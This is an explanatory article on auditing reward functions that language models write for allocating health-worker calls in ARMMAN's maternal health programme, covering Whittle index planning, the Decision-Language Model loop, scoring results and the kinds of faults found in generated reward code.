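# Auditing Rewards Written by Language Models Before They Allocate Scarce Resources

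## What is a reward written by a language model, and how does it decide who gets help?

A reward function is code that assigns a number to each state a person can be in. A program that hands out a limited resource, such as phone calls from health workers, looks for the allocation rule that maximizes the total of those numbers over time. Whoever writes the reward function therefore decides whose improvement counts, and how much. Writing one by hand is slow because it is hard to predict from a number in the code who will get help. Large language models offer a shortcut. An official types a request in ordinary words (the command), and the model returns a reward function in code (the generated reward).

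The official then has a line of Python that might not do what the command asked. Auditing the reward means checking this before anyone's help depends on it. In the best-documented case, which concerns mothers in India, published work has tested generated rewards only in simulation.

### The ARMMAN phone programme

ARMMAN, a non-profit that works with disadvantaged communities in India, runs a phone service called mMitra for pregnant women and new mothers. The service sends each woman automated voice messages of one to two minutes, timed to the stage of her pregnancy or her baby's age. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that about 90% of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line and that roughly 22% drop out within the first three months.

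Health workers phone some of the women themselves to answer their questions and encourage them to keep listening. There are far more women than the workers can call. In one trial, they could make 300 calls a week for a group of 3,000. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) describes a later trial with roughly 285 to 330 calls a week. Each woman could get only one call, and only if she had answered at least one automated message in the previous four weeks.

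For planning purposes, a woman counts as "engaged" in a given week if she listened to at least one automated message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaged" otherwise. Engagement is a stand-in for health, which the programme aims to improve. The evidence that it is a reasonable stand-in is recent and moderate. Dasgupta and colleagues compared women who had received calls with similar women in a control group and found a 28% higher score on a question about taking calcium pills after delivery (p = 0.041). The score for iron pills was 22% higher, but this missed the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.098).

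### Restless bandits and the Whittle index

The software that picks the women treats the task as a restless bandit, a model in which many people each move between states with certain probabilities. The literature calls these people "arms", after the levers of slot machines, and the bandit is "restless" because they move whether or not anyone intervenes. In each round the planner may intervene on at most K people, where K is the budget. The policy is the rule that picks those people based on everyone's current state.

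ARMMAN's system describes each woman with only four probabilities. These are her chances of being engaged next week with and without a call, first if she is engaged now and then if she is not. The system estimates them from her listening records and registration details, such as age, education, income bracket and phone ownership. For a woman who is not engaged now, uplift is the difference between her chance with a call and her chance without one.

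The default reward is R(s) = s, where s is 1 for engaged and 0 for not engaged, so each engaged week earns one point, whoever the woman is. The planner maximises the sum over all women and all future weeks, with later weeks counting for less according to a discount factor γ below 1. The SAHELI system scheduled real calls with this reward from April 2022 and served more than 350,000 mothers. Verma and colleagues report that in a seven-week trial with 23,003 women, restless-bandit scheduling reduced the cumulative loss of engagement by 32% compared with a group that got no calls, while calling women in rotation reduced it by 5%. These field results are for the default reward. A different R would give the same planner a different goal, and the trial did not measure how well the planner would achieve it.

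Finding the best policy exactly is computationally out of reach for thousands of people, so planners use a shortcut that Peter Whittle proposed in 1988. Take one woman on her own, and imagine that the planner receives a payment m in every week in which she does not get a call. With a very large payment it is better to leave her alone. With none, a useful call is worth making. Her Whittle index is the smallest payment at which the planner no longer cares which of the two happens. *Limited Resource Allocation in a Non-Markovian World* (2023) gives the equations for the maternal health setting, which in slightly plainer notation are:

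```
Q(s, no call) = m + R(s) + γ · Σ P(s' | s, no call) · V(s')
Q(s, call)    =     R(s) + γ · Σ P(s' | s, call)    · V(s')
V(s)          = the larger of the two
```

Here Q is the long-run value of an action in state s, P is the probability of moving to state s', and V is the value of a state if the planner acts well from then on. The index is the smallest m that makes the two Q values equal. A call that would change little has a low index, because a small added reward m makes up for skipping it. Under the policy, the K women with the highest indices get a call each week.

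The imaginary payment comes from a relaxation by Whittle, which *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) explains in a short tutorial. Whittle replaced the weekly budget with one that need only hold on average. The limit then acts as a price on intervening, which splits one huge problem into a small problem per person. The resulting policy is a heuristic. It often comes close to the best possible policy, according to *On learning Whittle index policy for restless bandits with scalable regret* (2022), and in some settings it is optimal. But *Indexability is Not Enough for Whittle* (2022) constructs a case where it does arbitrarily badly. One kind of person yields a reward of 1 once after an intervention and then nothing more. Another kind yields slightly less, 1 − ε, but keeps yielding it for as long as the interventions continue. The index is γ for the first kind and γ(1 − ε) for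 the second, so the policy serves the first kind and forgoes a stream of rewards that, with γ near 1, is worth many times more. When an auditor sees a strange allocation, the policy can therefore be at fault even if the reward is fine.

### What a multiplier in the reward does

If the code multiplies one woman's reward by a positive constant c, so that her engaged weeks earn c points each, her index also becomes c times as large. Replacing R, m and V with cR, cm and cV in the equations above multiplies every term on the right-hand side by c, and therefore each Q. The last line still holds because multiplying two numbers by a positive c doesn't change which is larger. So c times the old values solve the new equations, and this is the only solution because discounted equations of this type have only one. Calling and not calling, which were equally good at a payment of m, are now equally good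 at a payment of cm.

*Refined Thompson Learning for Adaptive Bandits* (2026) proves the same result for computing jobs in data centres, where the type of workload multiplies the reward. The proof requires the multiplier to stay fixed from one step to the next. This holds well enough over a few weeks for a weight based on a woman's education level, but would not for one based on something that changes quickly.

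So only the ratios between people's weights affect the ranking. A reward that gives 3 points to some women and 6 to others produces the same ranking as one that gives 1 and 2. A weight of zero makes a woman's index zero, which puts her behind everyone whom a call would help at all. A weight above zero scales the index that a woman's own probabilities produce, so a large weight on someone whom a call would barely affect may still leave her far down the list.

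Generated rewards prioritize people by their features. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) defines a global reward function as a single function over features that becomes each person's own reward once her feature values are filled in. In the paper's example, the command is to prioritize two traits, and the code adds a term for each. A person with both traits gets 2s and a person with one gets s, so the first is more likely to receive the resource. How much more likely depends on how both of them, and everyone else in the queue, respond to the resource.

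Looking only one week ahead makes the arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. For a woman who is not engaged, a call raises next week's expected reward by her weight times her uplift. The payment that makes up for skipping the call is that amount times γ, and γ is the same for everyone, so it cannot affect the ranking. Her priority is therefore

```
priority = reward weight × uplift
```

The full index looks further. It gives extra credit to a woman who, once engaged, tends to stay engaged without further help.

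### How the Decision-Language Model writes a reward

Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, built what they believe to be the first system that steers a public health allocation in this way. They worked with ARMMAN, used Google's Gemini Pro as the language model, and based their simulated women on anonymised records of 7,668 mothers. They did not use the generated rewards to schedule real calls.

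The loop begins with a prompt containing a command, for example "While still prioritizing all, slightly focus on the oldest by age distribution", which is the only part a human has to supply. The prompt also contains a numbered list of yes-or-no features covering age brackets, languages, education levels, who owns the phone, preferred calling times, the registering organisation and income brackets. Under the prompt's instructions, the model must write a single line of Python that uses the variable `state` and the feature array, and the reward must go up when the state improves. The model must also give a rationale, which is an explanation of how the function serves the command.

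One part of the guidance deserves a closer look. The sample prompt includes a worked example for a command about older and richer women, and its answer is

```
state * 0.1 + 2 * state * (agent_feats[11] and agent_feats[42])
```

where entry 11 marks ages 51 to 60 and entry 42 the highest income bracket. The researchers also wrote a reference reward for each command, their yardstick for the generated ones, which they call "Base". These reference rewards have the same form: 0.1 for everybody, plus 2 for the favoured group. The model never sees the reference reward for its own command, but it does see the pattern and the two numbers that all the reference rewards share. That probably makes agreement with the yardstick easier than it would be for an official whose idea of "slightly" no one has put into the prompt.

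The model uses the prompt to write candidate rewards, two per round in the published experiments. The system then trains a policy from scratch for each candidate. It does this by training a neural network with proximal policy optimisation, a common method of learning by trial and error, rather than by computing Whittle indices. Each network trains on only 500 simulated steps per woman, so two candidates can differ in outcome partly because one network happened to learn better.

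Next the system runs each trained policy in simulation and compiles an outcome table. It counts the weeks that women spent engaged and reports what share of the total fell to each age bracket, income bracket, education level and so on. For the command about the oldest women, one sample run had these two candidates:

| Generated reward, in words | Weight of a favoured woman relative to others | Share of engaged weeks, ages 51–60 |
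|---|---|---|
| 3 for everyone, plus 4 for ages 31 to 60 | 2.3 times | 28.17% |
| 0.1 for everyone, plus 2 for ages 41 to 60 | 21 times | 31.65% |

A weight's size is a poor guide to its effect. The weights here differ by a factor of nine, and the favoured age ranges also differ, but the oldest group's share changes by only about three and a half percentage points.

The language model then receives the command, the candidates and their outcome tables, and picks one candidate as the best. In this run it chose the second. The system pastes the winner into the next prompt as a previous best attempt, asks for new candidates, and repeats the training, the simulation and the choice. Behari and colleagues ran two rounds, and in their simulations the final rewards came close on average to the human-written ones. No human judgement enters between the command and the final reward unless somebody looks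 at the tables.

Later work has kept the loop but changed parts of it. *Balancing Act*, by Verma and colleagues, generated four candidate rewards a round for five rounds, giving a pool of 20 for each command, and simulated a population of 2,100 people with 210 interventions a week. It replaced the trained network with the Whittle index policy, which made the simulations faster and more stable. This also makes an audit easier, because randomness in training can no longer cause differences between outcome tables. The paper then used an explicit welfare function, instead of the language model, to make the final choice. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses writing rewards for ARMMAN's programme as a task, for a method that trains language models on preferences between pairs of answers.

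### The four things an audit compares

After a run of the loop, an auditor has the command, the code, the rationale and the simulated allocation, which shows who receives the calls and which groups gain engagement. An audit compares these four with one another. The experiments also had a reference reward for comparison, but an official with a new command has none, because an official who had one would not need to ask a model for a reward.

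The command, code, rationale and allocation can disagree in several ways. The code may pick out the wrong group, or give the right group a negligible weight. The rationale may not match the code. The model writes both in the same answer, before any simulation has run, so the rationale can only describe what the code is meant to do, not its results. Even when the command, code and rationale agree, the allocation may not be the one intended, because it depends on how people respond to calls, which appears in none of the three.

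The command is also an uncertain standard because it can be ambiguous. Some commands are vague about degree, such as "slightly focus on the oldest". The reference reward for that command gives 2.1 points for an engaged week by a woman in the oldest bracket and 0.1 for anyone else, a ratio of 21 to 1. One generated reward for it used 1.2 to 1, which many readers would find closer to "slightly". Other commands are vague about whom they mean. In the command to infer "technical challenges in reaching the phone", the researchers meant women whose phone belongs to a husband or another family member. In a sample run, the model settled on a reward that put its largest weights on women under 31 and on Gujarati speakers, with a smaller one for family-owned phones and none for husbands' phones. Behari and colleagues conclude that such commands may need more human input. Still other commands name one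 trait but describe another. The command to prioritize "impoverished younger mothers" called for combining age and education, and its reference reward uses illiteracy to measure poverty even though the feature list includes income brackets.

Only the person who gave an ambiguous command can clarify what they meant, since comparing the command with the code cannot settle it. It is best to ask them before looking at the simulated results, which may otherwise influence the answer.

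### A population of 100

An invented population of 100 women, none of them currently engaged, illustrates these comparisons. Health workers can make 20 calls this week. The women fall into four groups by income and education, and everyone in a group has the same uplift. The audit covers only one week ahead, so each woman's priority is her reward weight times her uplift. Under the default reward, every weight is 1, so the women are ranked by uplift alone.

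| Group | Income | Education | People | Uplift | Calls under the default reward | Expected gain in engaged people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | low | low | 30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | low | high | 10 | 0.30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| C | high | low | 20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| D | high | high | 40 | 0.25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Total | | | 100 | | 20 | 5.5 |

All ten women in B get a call. The other ten calls go to D, where 40 women are tied and a random draw can choose among them. The expected gain is 10 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.25 = 5.5 more engaged people than with no calls. No other way of allocating the 20 calls has a higher expected gain.

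The uplifts here are exact because they are invented, but in the real programme they are rough estimates. Health workers make few calls relative to the number of women, so the records contain few examples of what happens after a call. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues found the estimates so noisy that they replaced the probabilities under a call with synthetic ones.

The default allocation gives no calls to the 50 women with low education, who are half the population, although the default reward doesn't refer to education. It appears to favour the poor when the women are grouped by income, because the 40 low-income women get 10 calls and the 60 high-income women also get 10. But the low-income women who get calls are all in B, the better-educated quarter of the low-income women.

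Suppose an official gives the command "prioritise low-income mothers", and the model returns a reward that counts each engaged week of a low-income woman double. The code targets the right group, and a rationale that described it as giving low-income mothers twice the weight would be true. The priorities become 0.20 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.25 for D. B still ranks first and D second, so they still get ten calls each and A still gets none. A overtakes D only when the weight on low income exceeds 2.5, and all ten of D's calls then move to A at once.

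## How far do generated rewards depart from what was asked?

Generated rewards stay close to the command when judged by the engagement they produce, but their code often departs far from it. In the main experiment, from 2024, policies trained on generated rewards achieved more than nine tenths of the improvement over random calling that a policy trained on a human-written reward achieved. Many of the generated rewards used features that the human-written reward did not, and some set conditions that no woman could meet. Judging either the engagement or the code requires a standard for what the official wanted, and there are two in the literature.

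### Two yardsticks for intent

Behari and colleagues treat the reference reward as the truth. They train a policy on the generated reward, run it in simulation, and score it with the reference reward. This assumes that whoever wrote the reference reward read the command correctly and gave the right features the right weights.

Some of the reference rewards are questionable. For the command about "technical challenges in reaching the phone", the reference reward in an earlier version of the paper favoured women whose phone belongs to a husband or relative, and gave a bonus one-fifth as large for low income. The final version drops income. Another command favours women who "likely work early in the morning and late at night". Its reference reward picks women who want their calls between 8:30 and 10:30 am or between 12:30 and 3:30 pm. In the earlier version, six of ten generated rewards used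 7:30 to 9:30 pm for "late at night", which seems at least as sensible. The command doesn't specify whether a preferred calling time shows when a woman works or when she is free. A generated reward can therefore follow the command and still score lower because it differs from the reference.

The other point of comparison is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain examples of good decisions. *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (Jain, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to ARMMAN's programme. No expert can decide every call for thousands of women, so its method, WHIRL, starts from a goal for the whole population, such as moving calls from low-risk to high-risk women.

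The manager of the service calls looks at which groups received calls over the past ten weeks and states a goal. The program then edits the records of those weeks, moving calls from women in one group to women in another and choosing the women at random within each group. It treats the edited records as an expert's decisions and adjusts a separate reward for each woman until a Whittle index policy would have been likely to make the edited calls. It uses a softened policy that gives each woman a probability of a call, because a strict cut-off would hide the effect of small adjustments. The program then simulates the coming weeks under the old and new rewards, and the manager either approves the change or states a new goal.

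This method defines intent as who should get the calls, so nobody has to choose a weight. But it assumes that the manager has no preference among the women within a group. It also produces a list of numbers for the 2,127 women in this study rather than a rule that someone could read or apply to a newcomer.

A reference reward can itself be flawed, as a reward that Jain and colleagues wrote by hand shows. It gave 0.3 for a low-risk woman whether or not she was engaged, so calling her could not increase the reward. For a high-risk woman, it gave 1 if she was engaged and 0 if she was not. This targets the right group, but in simulation 388 of the 597 high-risk women had no chance of ever getting a call, compared with 7 under the learned reward. Presumably the calls kept going to the high-risk women who responded best. If this had been the reference reward, a generated reward that copied it exactly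 would have had a perfect score.

### The 2024 experiment

Behari and colleagues tested 16 commands, each beginning "While still prioritizing all", on their simulated population of 7,668 mothers, and repeated the runs with 200 random seeds. They scored each policy as follows:

```
score = (R − R_random) / (R_reference − R_random)
```

R is the points the policy earns under the reference reward, R_random is what random calling earns, and R_reference is what a policy trained on the reference reward earns. A score of 0 means the policy does no better than random calling, and a score of 1 means it does as well as the policy trained on the reference reward.

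The paper gives average scores of 0.93 for the full loop, 0.87 without reflection and 0.57 for the default reward. "Reflection" is its name for the step in which the model compares outcome tables, picks a candidate and tries again. The paper's own table of results by command gives slightly lower averages, 0.92 and 0.85. Some of its rows are:

| Whom the command favours | Default reward | Without reflection | With reflection |
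|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest women | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Women with low education | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Youngest and oldest women | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Women registered by an NGO who prefer evening calls | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Women with technical challenges | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Average of all 16 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

With reflection, the generated rewards beat the default reward on all 16 commands at the 5% significance level. Reflection significantly improved results on eight commands, but the average fell on four. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering did not significantly improve results.

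The default reward does not take the command into account, but it scores 0.57 because calling women who respond well earns points under almost any reward. A fairer test of whether a reward follows the command uses the default reward as the baseline instead of random calling. Against that baseline, the full loop closes about four fifths of the remaining gap on average, but only about half for the command about low education.

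These scores describe Gemini Pro as it was in 2024, and later work has mostly addressed other questions. *Prioritization Strategies for LLM-Designed Restless Bandit Rewards* (2025), a later version of the *Balancing Act* paper by Verma and colleagues, calls the Decision-Language Model "not properly equipped" for commands with several goals. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* fine-tunes a model for the ARMMAN task but uses a different measure, how often a scoring model prefers the fine-tuned model's answers. The 2024 commands were in English, and CeRAI's *LLM-based Fine Tuning of Restless Multi-armed Bandits for Public Health*, a project at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, aims to find out whether the approach is fair when people use other languages. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) still counts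 reward writing among the tasks where language models have several limitations.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 16 commands with a newer model. A current model would probably write fewer contradictory conditions, because those are ordinary coding mistakes. Better coding would not help it identify which meaning of an ambiguous command the official intended.

### How a reward can use the wrong features and still score well

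Behari and colleagues also compared the features in the code. Precision is the share of a generated reward's features that also appear in the reference reward, and recall is the share of the reference reward's features that the generated reward includes. Several commands had values below 0.5. For the command about technical challenges, which scored 0.92, precision was between 0.04 and 0.06, so about one in twenty of the generated reward's features appeared in the reference.

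The two results are compatible because the score depends on the allocation, and very different code can produce the same allocation. The invented population of 100 women illustrates this. Suppose the command is "prioritise low-income mothers" and the reference reward has the usual form, 0.1 for everyone plus 2 for the favoured group, so a low-income woman counts 21 times as much as a woman outside that group. The best 20 calls go to the ten women in B and ten of the women in A, for a total of 10 × 0.30 × 2.1 + 10 × 0.10 × 2.1 = 8.4 points. Twenty random calls are worth 2.8 points on average.

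| Reward | Precision | Who gets the 20 calls | Points under the reference reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income × 21 (reference) | 1 | 10 in B, 10 in A | 8.40 | 1.00 |
| Low income × 3 | 1 | 10 in B, 10 in A | 8.40 | 1.00 |
| 1, plus 2 for low income and 0.2 for low education | 0.5 | 10 in B, 10 in A | 8.40 | 1.00 |
| Low income × 2 | 1 | 10 in B, 10 in D | 6.55 | 0.67 |
| Default | none used | 10 in B, 10 in D | 6.55 | 0.67 |
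| High education × 2 | 0 | 10 in B, 10 in D | 6.55 | 0.67 |
| Low education × 2 | 0 | 20 in C | 0.40 | −0.43 |

The third reward includes a feature that nobody asked for, but it is too weak to change the ranking, so the score is still perfect. Doubling the weight on high education ignores income and has nothing to do with the command, but it scores exactly as well as doubling the weight on low income. Doubling the weight on low education also uses the wrong feature, and it does worse than random calling. The last two rewards have the same precision.

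A goal stated in terms of calls, as in WHIRL, would distinguish some of these cases without a reference reward. If the official wants to move calls from high-income to low-income women, doubling the weight on low income fails because it moves no calls, while tripling it moves ten.

Sample runs from the experiment show similar overlaps. For a command favouring middle-aged Marathi speakers, one candidate reward gave Marathi speakers aged 31 to 50 a weight of 36 relative to everyone else. The other gave them a weight of only 2 and left out those over 40. Marathi speakers had 83.1% of the engaged weeks under the first and 81.7% under the second. Women aged 41 to 50 had a slightly larger share under the reward that omitted them, 1.23% against 1.16%. These figures count every engaged week, including those that would have happened without a call, which makes the difference between the rewards harder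 to see.

Calls also have a weak effect on listening. In one of Jain and colleagues' simulations, moving calls towards less educated women and women without their own phone raised calls to women without their own phone by 54%, but raised their listening by only 1%. When the effect is this weak, the score divides one small difference by another, and chance variation in training can influence the result.

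In the earlier version of the paper, which used ten seeds instead of 200, the loop scored 1.46 on the command to favour the lowest earners, compared with 1 for the reference reward. One representative reward gave the two lowest income brackets a weight of 101 relative to everyone else, while the reference reward used a weight of 11 and covered three brackets. Behari and colleagues attribute the higher score to large weights helping a briefly trained network learn faster, and they expect the advantage to shrink with longer training. A score near or above 1 therefore does not prove that the generated reward favours the same people as the reference.

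### Two commands compared with their code

For the command to "slightly focus on the oldest", the reference reward uses a weight of 21, while the generated reward uses 1.2, even after reflection. The average score for this command over all runs was 0.99. This one reward may have scored differently, but the average is so close to 1 that few runs can have gone badly. Such different weights can have nearly the same effect when the favoured women already rank just below the cut-off, because even a small increase in priority then moves them above it.

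That would be true of the simulated women, but not necessarily of other populations. In the invented population, a weight of 1.2 on low income changes none of the calls, while a weight of 21 sends all 20 to low-income women. So we can't tell from the good score which weight the official meant by "slightly".

With "technical challenges", the reference reward uses only phone ownership, while the candidate the model chose puts its largest weights on younger women and Gujarati speakers. The rejected candidate included both husbands' and relatives' phones, though only for women aged 31 to 50. The two candidates' outcome tables differ by at most about one percentage point in any row, so the model had almost nothing to base its choice on. Gujarati speakers had 0% of the engaged weeks in both tables, which suggests the simulation included few or none. In a district with many Gujarati speakers, the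 same line of code could redirect a large share of the calls.

### Four kinds of fault

The published examples contain four kinds of fault, and some rewards have more than one.

| Fault | Example | What the code reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong feature | Gujarati speakers, for "technical challenges" | The feature, which a reader can compare with the command |
| Wrong weight | 1.2 or 21, for "slightly" | The number, but not how many calls it will move |
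| Wrong logic | Youngest AND oldest, where the command needs OR | A condition that nobody can meet |
| Unresolved ambiguity | Income or illiteracy, for "impoverished" | Only the meaning that the model chose |

Logic faults are the easiest to prove, because some are wrong whatever the official meant. The earlier version of the paper lists ten generated rewards for the command "Focus only on both the young and elderly". Four match the reference reward. Three require a woman to be in two age brackets at once, so they give no reward for anyone. The other three leave out the oldest bracket. The two-bracket requirement may arise because English lists groups with "and" where the code needs OR.

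These faults did not show up in the score, which averaged 1.13 for this command before reflection and 1.09 after it. If the three rewards that return zero did no better than random calling, the other seven would have had to average about 1.6 to produce either figure. Chance in the short training runs is a more likely explanation for these averages.

Other logic faults reverse the command. Of the ten rewards written to favour the lowest earners, one gives nothing for the two lowest brackets, one awards points only for the highest, and one gives 4 points for the poorest women and 5 for everyone else. These are probably first attempts, since the score for this command was 0.32 before reflection, below the default reward's 0.71. Reflection can expose a fault like this because the outcome table shows the poorest women losing out.

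A less obvious logic fault is a bonus that doesn't depend on engagement. In another run from the earlier version, the command was to focus on the most elderly, and the model chose a reward that gives women aged 51 to 60 an extra point whether they are engaged or not. A call does not change that point, so it adds the same amount to the value of calling and of not calling, and a Whittle index policy would ignore it. The reward gives extra weight to engagement only for women aged 41 to 50. The reward still looked like a success because the outcome table showed the oldest women accounting for 72% of the engaged weeks.

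The reward chosen for "technical challenges" in that version has the same defect. It subtracts 3 points from any woman who has at least one of ten features, including all three organisations that register women. Every woman in the outcome table belongs to one of these organisations, so the reward is just the default minus 3 points for everyone, and it prioritizes nobody.

Readers can also spot a wrong feature if they know what the command meant, but otherwise a good choice can look like an error. The earlier version includes a command to favour "low income impoverished youth" by combining age and education. All ten generated rewards use the lowest income bracket. The reference reward uses only youth and illiteracy, so the precision measure counts income as an error, although the command mentions it. One of the ten also restricts its bonus to young women with a degree, which is harder to defend.

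A reader can see the weights in the code but cannot judge them from the code alone. For example, in the invented population, the outcome depends on whether the weight on low income is above or below 2.5, a threshold determined by the uplifts.

A generated reward usually doesn't show that the command was ambiguous, because the model picks one meaning and writes the reward without indicating any doubt. In the earlier experiments, however, Gemini Pro often responded to extremely vague commands by saying there was "not enough information specified to solve the task" and wrote no reward. Behari and colleagues discuss this as a limit of reflection, but such a reply is more useful to an official than a guess, because it exposes the ambiguity before a reward is used to allocate calls.

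## What can a person find by reading the reward code?

Someone who reads the code carefully can find a wrong feature, a missing category, a condition that nobody meets or a bonus with the wrong sign without running a simulation. But they can't tell from the code alone how many calls a weight will move. Studies of games and driving show that trained people often misjudge what a reward will cause, even when it has only four numbers.

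### Features and categories

The reviewer first lists the features in the code by name. Generated rewards identify features by number, as in `agent_feats[11]`, so the reviewer has to look each one up and can easily make a mistake. In their comments on one sample run, Behari and colleagues say that a reward uses the two oldest age groups, which they number 9 and 10. In their feature list, however, 9 and 10 stand for ages 31 to 40 and 41 to 50, and the oldest group is 11. The published list begins at 7 because the researchers hid entries 0 to 6 as sensitive. The array still has 43 entries, so the reviewer should also check that no feature number below 7 appears in the code.

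The reviewer then looks for categories that the command seems to cover but the code omits. Human-written rewards have such gaps too. One command favours "the bottom 12.5% of the income_bracket distribution". There are eight income brackets, so this presumably means the lowest one, whatever share of the women it contains. That bracket is "no income", but the human-written reference reward gives the bonus to the next one up instead, for incomes of 0 to 5,000. The reference reward for a similar command, about the absolute lowest earners, includes both brackets. The "no income" bracket has the number −1, which many datasets use for a missing answer, so the researchers may have had a reason to leave it out, but only someone who knows how ARMMAN collected the data could confirm this.

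The categories in the data can also fail to match the command. One command favours women who prefer calls after 7 pm, but the calling slots in the data run from 5:30 to 7:30 pm and from 7:30 to 9:30 pm. The reference reward uses only the later slot, so a woman who prefers calls at 7:15 gets no bonus. The data do not record the exact time, so better code cannot fix this, and the official has to choose which slot to use.

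### Logic, missing values and signs

Logic needs a separate check because a reward can contain all the right features and combine them wrongly. Behari and colleagues measured how often generated rewards that included every feature of the reference reward also matched its logic. Across the 12 commands with several features, the rate ranged from 62% to 90% and averaged about 77%. It was 64% for the command about the lowest earners, even though the reference rule only requires a woman to be in any one of three income brackets.

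Python also evaluates `and` before `or`, which can mislead a reader. The condition `low_income or young and illiterate` covers every low-income woman, whatever her age or education, as well as young illiterate women. If the official wants illiterate women who are either poor or young, the code needs parentheses, as in `(low_income or young) and illiterate`. A reader can test the condition by describing one woman who meets it and one who does not.

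A person reading the reward code can find conditions that no woman can meet, so the bonus is never given, or that every woman meets, so the bonus doesn't target anyone. One reward that Behari and colleagues show for "technical challenges" gives a bonus if the husband owns the phone and the woman is registered with any of three organisations. The feature list has only those three organisations, so every woman with a complete record meets the second condition. The rule therefore depends only on whether the husband owns the phone, and it leaves out phones that belong to other relatives, which the reference reward includes.

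The official needs to decide how the reward should treat people with incomplete records. Each category is a separate yes-or-no entry, so a woman whose income is unknown may have a 0 in all eight income entries. A bonus for low income then excludes her, while a bonus for everyone outside the top bracket includes her. Either could be right, but the official should choose knowingly.

To check the signs, the reviewer compares the reward for the same woman when she is engaged and when she is not. If the reward is lower when she is engaged, the planner gains by not calling her. A minus sign in front of a bonus can also lower the ranking of the group it was meant to favour, even though engagement still adds to the reward for every woman.

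### One weight per subgroup

The same comparison gives each woman's weight:

```
weight = R(engaged) − R(not engaged)
```

A reviewer can ignore any part of a reward that does not affect how it ranks policies. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) suggests replacing a reward with the simplest equivalent one before reading it. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant preserves the order. So does "potential shaping", which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. Over time these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state, which the policy cannot affect.

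If Φ has the same value k in both states, shaping adds the constant (γ − 1)k every week. A reviewer can therefore find a woman's weight by subtracting her reward when she is not engaged from her reward when she is. Dividing every weight by the smallest positive one then makes the ratios easy to read.

In tests on a 10-by-10 grid and a simple car-control task, Jenner and Gleave recovered simple patterns from rewards that shaping had made hard to read. Rewards learned from data remained noisy, probably because they contained real errors. Their evidence is a set of plots, and they did not test whether readers make fewer mistakes. They also warn that equivalent rewards can differ in how easy they are to learn from. This matters for the briefly trained networks in the Decision-Language Model but not for a Whittle index policy computed exactly.

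One generated reward for the command to favour the youngest and oldest women shows how much this helps:

```
4s² + 10s × (ages 41–60) + 17s × (ages 10–30)
```

Since s is 0 or 1, s² equals s, so the weights are 21 for ages 10 to 30, 4 for ages 31 to 40 and 14 for ages 41 to 60. The table shows each reward's weights divided by its smallest weight, and also includes the reference reward and an example from after reflection.

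| Age | Reference reward | Generated, before reflection | Generated, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 21 | 5.25 | 141 |
| 21–30 | 1 | 5.25 | 1 |
| 31–40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 41–50 | 1 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 51–60 | 21 | 3.5 | 101 |

The earlier reward favours four of the five age brackets, including ages 21 to 30, which probably cover most women in a programme for expectant and new mothers. The later reward favours the right brackets but gives the youngest women a weight of 141, although the command includes the word "slightly".

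### Every combination of features

Working out the weights by hand is practical with two or three features. With more, a few lines of code can do it:

```
for person in every_combination_of_features:
    print(person, reward(1, person) - reward(0, person))
```

If each woman belongs to exactly one age bracket, language, education level, type of phone owner, calling slot, organisation and income bracket, there are 5 × 4 × 7 × 3 × 6 × 3 × 8 = 60,480 combinations. Adding "unknown" to each category raises this to 241,920, which a computer can still check easily. Most published rewards use few features, so grouping the results by weight leaves a short list.

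The list also shows whether two candidate rewards differ in more than their code. In *PRIORITY2REWARD*, Verma, Nguyen and colleagues describe a tool that lets health workers request rewards in plain language. They noticed that rewards with different code often give a large share of the population the same values, so the tool stores Whittle indices and reuses them.

Some combinations will match nobody in the current population, but they are still worth checking. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a neural network to reproduce a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square on a grid. When they tested it on handmade scenes with no goal, the network gave a value close to 1, because it had learned to detect the absence of a visible goal. Agents trained on this faulty reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even on a grid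 with two goals. Michaud and colleagues point out that the fault would be catastrophic if the grid contained an object that made the goals disappear. Similarly, an odd weight for a subgroup with no members does no harm today but could do harm after the programme expands.

### How well trained people judge rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, design a reward for an agent on a small grid. The agent must spend as much time as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and the food and water are in different corners. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

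In 53% of cases, the best behaviour under the reward was wrong for the task in at least one layout. 83% of the rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

Most participants scored each state by how good it seemed. One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Because rewards add up over 200 steps, the best plan under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though each number looks reasonable on its own. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

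A call reward that multiplies the state by a positive weight avoids this trap, because a woman who is not engaged adds no reward. But a reviewer can make a similar mistake by reading a weight of 2 as "these women matter twice as much" and assuming they will receive calls accordingly.

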